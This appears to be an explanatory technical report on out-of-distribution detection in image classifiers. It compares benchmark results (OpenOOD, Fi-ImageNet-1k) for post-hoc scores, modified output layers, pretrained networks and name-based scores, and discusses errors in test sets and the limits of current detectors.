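None of the modified output layers tested on a large shared ImageNet benchmark detects unfamiliar photographs as well as the best scores computed from an ordinary network after training. A few modified designs do best on small images. Switching to a large pretrained network can help more than either approach, but even these networks accept most photographs of unfamiliar classes that closely resemble familiar ones.

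### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because researchers kept testing their methods on different, sometimes flawed, sets of images. It has four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows the unfamiliar images for two of these four sets.

| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
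| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100; Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) | Handwritten digits; house numbers; textures; places |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard (49,000 photographs from 980 other categories); NINCO (5,879 photographs chosen by hand) | Plants from iNaturalist; textures; OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

For CIFAR, the researchers sorted the sets into near and far by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they called a set near if existing detectors did badly on it. On ImageNet, near-OOD images are harder than far-OOD images by definition.

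Methods may use some unfamiliar images for training or tuning, but none from the classes in the final test. The benchmark also reports accuracy on the known classes, which shows whether a method that detects more unfamiliar images classifies familiar ones worse.

The main measure is AUROC, so the results show how well a method detects unfamiliar images, not whether it cures overgeneralization.

### Modified outputs and scores added afterwards

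The methods in the first four rows of the table work on an ordinary network that has already been trained. ASH sets most of the features to zero before computing the logits, and ReAct caps unusually large features. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's feature vector is from those of training images.

The other rows change the outputs or the training. ARPL, the only method not yet described, learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class, and scores the class by its distance from that point. All figures except the accuracies are AUROCs.

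| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 76.2% |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 | 76.2% |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 | 76.2% |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 0.893 | 76.2% |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.891 | 0.955 | 0.708 | 0.855 | 74.9% |
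| ARPL | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.763 | 0.855 | 75.9% |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 76.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – | – |

LogitNorm and outlier exposure did best on CIFAR-10, where ASH was the worst method in the table. On ImageNet the order reversed, and ASH came first on both near and far images. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every dataset. The ImageNet figures come from a single network per method, so differences of one or two hundredths on near images mean little.

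The ImageNet comparison slightly favours scores added after training. The researchers often tested methods that change the training by fine-tuning an existing network for 30 passes over the data instead of training a new one. They also tuned the settings of scores such as ASH on held-out photographs from OpenImage-O, which supplies one of the far test sets.

These advantages don't fully explain the results. On the 200-class version, where every network trained for 100 passes, ASH still had a higher AUROC on far images (0.939) than LogitNorm (0.930), Generalized ODIN (0.923) or OpenMax (0.902).

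Outlier exposure has no ImageNet result because the researchers could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC on near images from 0.803 to 0.883. But its training outliers were photographs from other ImageNet classes, and one of the two near test sets also comes from ImageNet. On far images, outlier exposure reached 0.814, below Generalized ODIN's 0.857.

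Changing the training images can help as much as changing the outputs. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each photograph, raised ASH's AUROC on near ImageNet photographs from 0.782 to 0.822, the best near result in the study, and raised accuracy to 77.6%. A later leaderboard, HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, lists 0.814 for SCALE, another score applied after training, and 0.840 for ISH, which changes the training, so scores added to unmodified networks may no longer give the best results.

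### Designs that still lack a benchmark result

OpenOOD's published tables leave out most of the designs that aim to keep outputs low for inputs away from the training data, including COOL, PreLoad, DOC, the one-vs-rest product from *SLOVA*, evidential outputs and Bayesian last layers. Khanna and colleagues later tested their radial network on the ImageNet sets, where it scored below the best results for ordinary networks.

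MCD is the method in the tables most similar to COOL. It puts two output layers on the same features and uses outliers to train them to disagree. It raised the AUROC on near images from 0.880 to 0.910 for CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.803 to 0.771 for CIFAR-100. On the 200 ImageNet classes, it barely changed the result (0.833 to 0.836). Outlier exposure did better than MCD on all three.

This is weak evidence about COOL, which uses no outliers and multiplies its members' shares. But it shows that disagreement between duplicate outputs can lose its value as the number of classes grows, even when training explicitly encourages disagreement. COOL's own image tests did not go beyond CIFAR.

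### Familiar classes in unfamiliar styles

The standard test leaves out unusual images of the known classes, such as corrupted photographs and drawings. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, called full-spectrum detection, that adds these images to the familiar set. A good detector should accept them and still reject images of unknown classes.

Most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC on near-ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The best combination, AugMix training with a score based on stored class patterns, reached only 0.697.

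This result matters for any design that lowers its outputs away from the training data, because such a layer might correctly reject an unfamiliar object but also reject a known object in an unfamiliar style. The standard test measures only how well the layer rejects unfamiliar objects.

### The best score depends on the network

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026; first posted in November 2025) compares about 20 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer that was pretrained and then fine-tuned. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with either its 100 classes or its 20 broader ones) and Tiny ImageNet.

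The unfamiliar datasets were grouped into near, middle and far by their similarity to the known classes, measured using CLIP's image features.

The researchers measured errors among accepted inputs instead of AUROC. Their first measure is the error rate among accepted inputs, and their second is accepted errors as a share of all inputs. If a system accepts 800 of 1,000 inputs at one threshold and mislabels 40 of those, the first is 5% and the second is 4%. Both measures are averaged over all thresholds, and any label given to an unfamiliar input counts as an error. The researchers then ranked the scores in each test and used statistical tests to find groups of top-ranked scores that were too close to distinguish.

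| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors on familiar images | Softmax confidence, GEN | Softmax confidence, GEN |
| Detecting near images | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Detecting middle and far images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

GEN combines all the class probabilities into one number, and energy does the same with the logits. NNGuide uses similarity to training images, fDBD uses distance to the borders between classes, and CTM uses the angle between a feature vector and the typical feature vector of a class. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient, and kernel PCA uses the error in reconstructing a new feature vector from the main patterns in the training features.

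The researchers attribute the difference to how tightly the features cluster. VGG-13's features for Tiny ImageNet lay close to one point per class, so the angle between an input's features and that point was informative. The transformer's classes were more spread out, and its class averages matched its output weights less well. By the same reasoning, an output layer based on distance to one centre per class should suit networks like VGG-13 better.

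GradNorm was among the best scores on the fine-tuned transformer, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its AUROC on near images was 0.549, barely above chance.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features matter more than the choice of score. Their rankings show that the best score changes with the network, but not which choice matters more. The two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, and the transformer's pretraining images may have included some of the "unfamiliar" categories. The middle group for three of the four sets of known classes also includes resized LSUN photographs, which OpenOOD excludes because obvious artifacts make them too easy to detect.

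### What large pretrained networks change

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of features more directly. It applies the same 21 scores to eight ImageNet classifiers with different pretraining. The table gives the FPR95 (lower is better) of the best score for each network and test set.

| Network | Pretraining | Mean of 14 test sets | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
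|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 57.1% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k labels | 29.5% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | Unlabelled images, then ImageNet-21k labels | 21.2% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-g | Unlabelled images | 30.3% | 29.3% | 40.7% | 68.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | Unlabelled images | 27.8% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

Pretrained networks cut the average by about half or more without a new kind of output layer. Real users would see somewhat worse results, because they can't choose the best of 21 scores before knowing which unfamiliar images they will get.

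Some of the gain also comes from training on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. EVA02-L was trained partly on labels from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplies ImageNet-OOD's photographs. It beat DINOv3-7B by 19.6 points on ImageNet-OOD but by only 1.2 points on NINCO. Li and colleagues found a similar jump on ImageNet-OOD in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Pretraining helps plain softmax confidence less. In tests by Li and colleagues, softmax confidence accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50 and still accepted 56.2% with a large DINOv2 network, so better features do not eliminate confident wrong labels.

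The last column of the table uses a new and much harder test. Other researchers had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and left 2,597 without a label. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 among these that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled as an electric ray in ImageNet. People had approved the original labels, so these photographs are look-alikes that had fooled humans too. Every combination of classifier and score accepted at least 64% of them.

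### Naming the unknown classes

Models like CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. They can also compare it with names outside the list. If a(x, t) is the exponentiated similarity between image x and name t, the familiarity score is

s(x) = Σ a(x, known names) / [Σ a(x, known names) + Σ a(x, other names)]

This works like an extra class spread over thousands of outputs, but it needs only words, not outlier photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists of other names. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over eight models.

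| Other names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence) | 79.7% | 60.9% | 41.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words far from the known names | 74.6% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| About 20 close relatives of each class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| Both lists | 58.8% | 40.7% | 5.2% |
| The true names of the unfamiliar classes | 13.8% | 5.3% | – |

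The remote words worked very well for detecting plants, and the close relatives worked best for detecting look-alikes. Outlier photographs likewise help mainly against unfamiliar images that resemble them. Adding the close relatives made plant detection worse, probably because those names also draw similarity away from familiar photographs and so lower the threshold.

Nobody would have the true names in practice, but the last row shows that these models' features usually contain enough information to tell the look-alikes apart. The system lacks guidance on which differences to use.

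### Errors in the test sets

Many test photographs labeled "unfamiliar" actually show a known class, so detectors are penalized for correctly accepting them. The NINCO paper took 400 photographs from each of 11 popular test sets and removed those containing an ImageNet object. Only 208 remained from SSB-hard and 288 from the textures set, both of which OpenOOD uses.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on the full sets and on these cleaned samples. Its average FPR95 was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. FPR95 fell from 33.1% to 24.0% on SSB-hard, from 21.2% to 9.7% on textures and from 40.2% to 15.1% on a set of plant and animal species. The cleaned samples are small, and cleaning may also have removed some cluttered photographs that are harder for other reasons.

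The familiar set has errors too, as 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs (1.3%) are mislabelled and really are unfamiliar. FPR95 allows a detector to reject 5% of the familiar set, or 2,500 photographs. A perfect detector would reject all 655, which is about a quarter of that limit.

Balachandran reported a more severe failure in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026). The test used scanned documents from the Tobacco collection, with memos as the unfamiliar class. A detector that measures how a network's features react when parts of the network are switched off had an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

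The network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC of a standard distance score rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

Balachandran turned this into a check for other tests. If a simple classifier trained with labels can separate the "unfamiliar" class almost perfectly but the usual detectors do badly, the class may have leaked into the familiar data. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

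It then flagged only one of 24 standard image comparisons, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10. Those datasets are hard to tell apart, and Balachandran found no leak there. The memo fault is therefore no reason to distrust the main image benchmarks. The fault came from one badly built split, and the paper that introduced the detection method had held out its unfamiliar class correctly.

### The "wrong questions" argument

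Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect benchmark would leave a deeper problem, because neither scores based on logits nor scores based on features measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Logit scores measure only doubt between known labels, and feature scores measure only whether a feature vector is unusual.

To measure the errors that no feature-based score could avoid, researchers trained a linear "oracle" classifier on the feature vectors of both familiar images and unfamiliar ones, which a real detector would not have. They tested it on new images from the same sources, using four ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar datasets, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. In a later test with larger networks, the biggest DINOv2 model had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD.

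"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate feature vectors that a linear one cannot. The problem is clearer in a smaller experiment, where a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. A distance score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. The researchers used the unfamiliar images to find how many of the main directions in the feature space to keep, then measured distance only along those. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But for one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants. A designer would therefore need to know the unfamiliar images in advance to choose the best number of directions.

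Balachandran found a similar gap in clean tests. For posts from a Macintosh hardware newsgroup, a linear classifier with labels reached an AUROC of 0.882, while the best of three ordinary detectors reached 0.595.

Scores based on logits fail differently. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have more than one correct label, so the network is unsure about them even though they are familiar. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures caused the opposite problem, because the network labeled them so confidently that detection was close to chance.

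Li and colleagues also report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. This is a less convincing example of failure because SNLI uses the same three labels, so most users would want the model to answer.

### Do the proposed remedies escape the argument?

An extra class comes closest, because it can estimate the probability that an input is unfamiliar, but its success depends on the outliers chosen for training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

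Outlier exposure improved detection of most unknown classes in the CIFAR-10 tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes. A network that learns to give unusual images low confidence may also do so when those images show a known class, such as cats.

As the training set grows, fewer values for the weights remain plausible, so a Bayesian last layer becomes less uncertain and the network behaves more like an ordinary one. Li and colleagues saw this happen in a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. This is a problem because a larger training set does not in itself make a strange input more familiar.

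### Imperfect detectors and the classifier's own mistakes

A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly what its user wants to know. EVA02-L rejected about 83% of NINCO photographs while accepting 95% of familiar ones, which could prevent many confident errors. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

Their standard is also impossible to meet fully, because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like or how often they will occur. The argument is therefore strongest against claims that a detector will work on any unfamiliar input, and weaker against a detector for a specific use, where engineers can collect likely examples and measure the error rate.

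A stronger reply is to judge a confidence score by a different goal: how well it catches all of a classifier's failures, whatever their cause. Jaeger and colleagues (2022) argued for this standard, according to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. It counts a mislabeled photo of an ordinary dog as a failure, but not a correctly labeled photo of a blurred one. Under this standard, simple softmax confidence often did better than more complex methods.

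The share of errors caused by unknown classes depends on the classifier's accuracy on familiar ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs belong to unknown classes and all 500 are mislabeled. An ImageNet network with 76.2% accuracy would also mislabel about 2,260 of the 9,500 familiar images, so unknown classes would cause about 18% of its errors. A CIFAR-10 network with 95.1% accuracy would mislabel only about 470 familiar images, so unknown classes would cause just over half of its errors.

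For the ImageNet network, a score that measures doubt between known labels addresses most of the errors. But any label given to an unknown class is also an error, so confidently labeling a dog "truck" is still a failure under the changed goal. As classifiers become more accurate on familiar inputs, errors on unknown classes make up a larger share of all errors.
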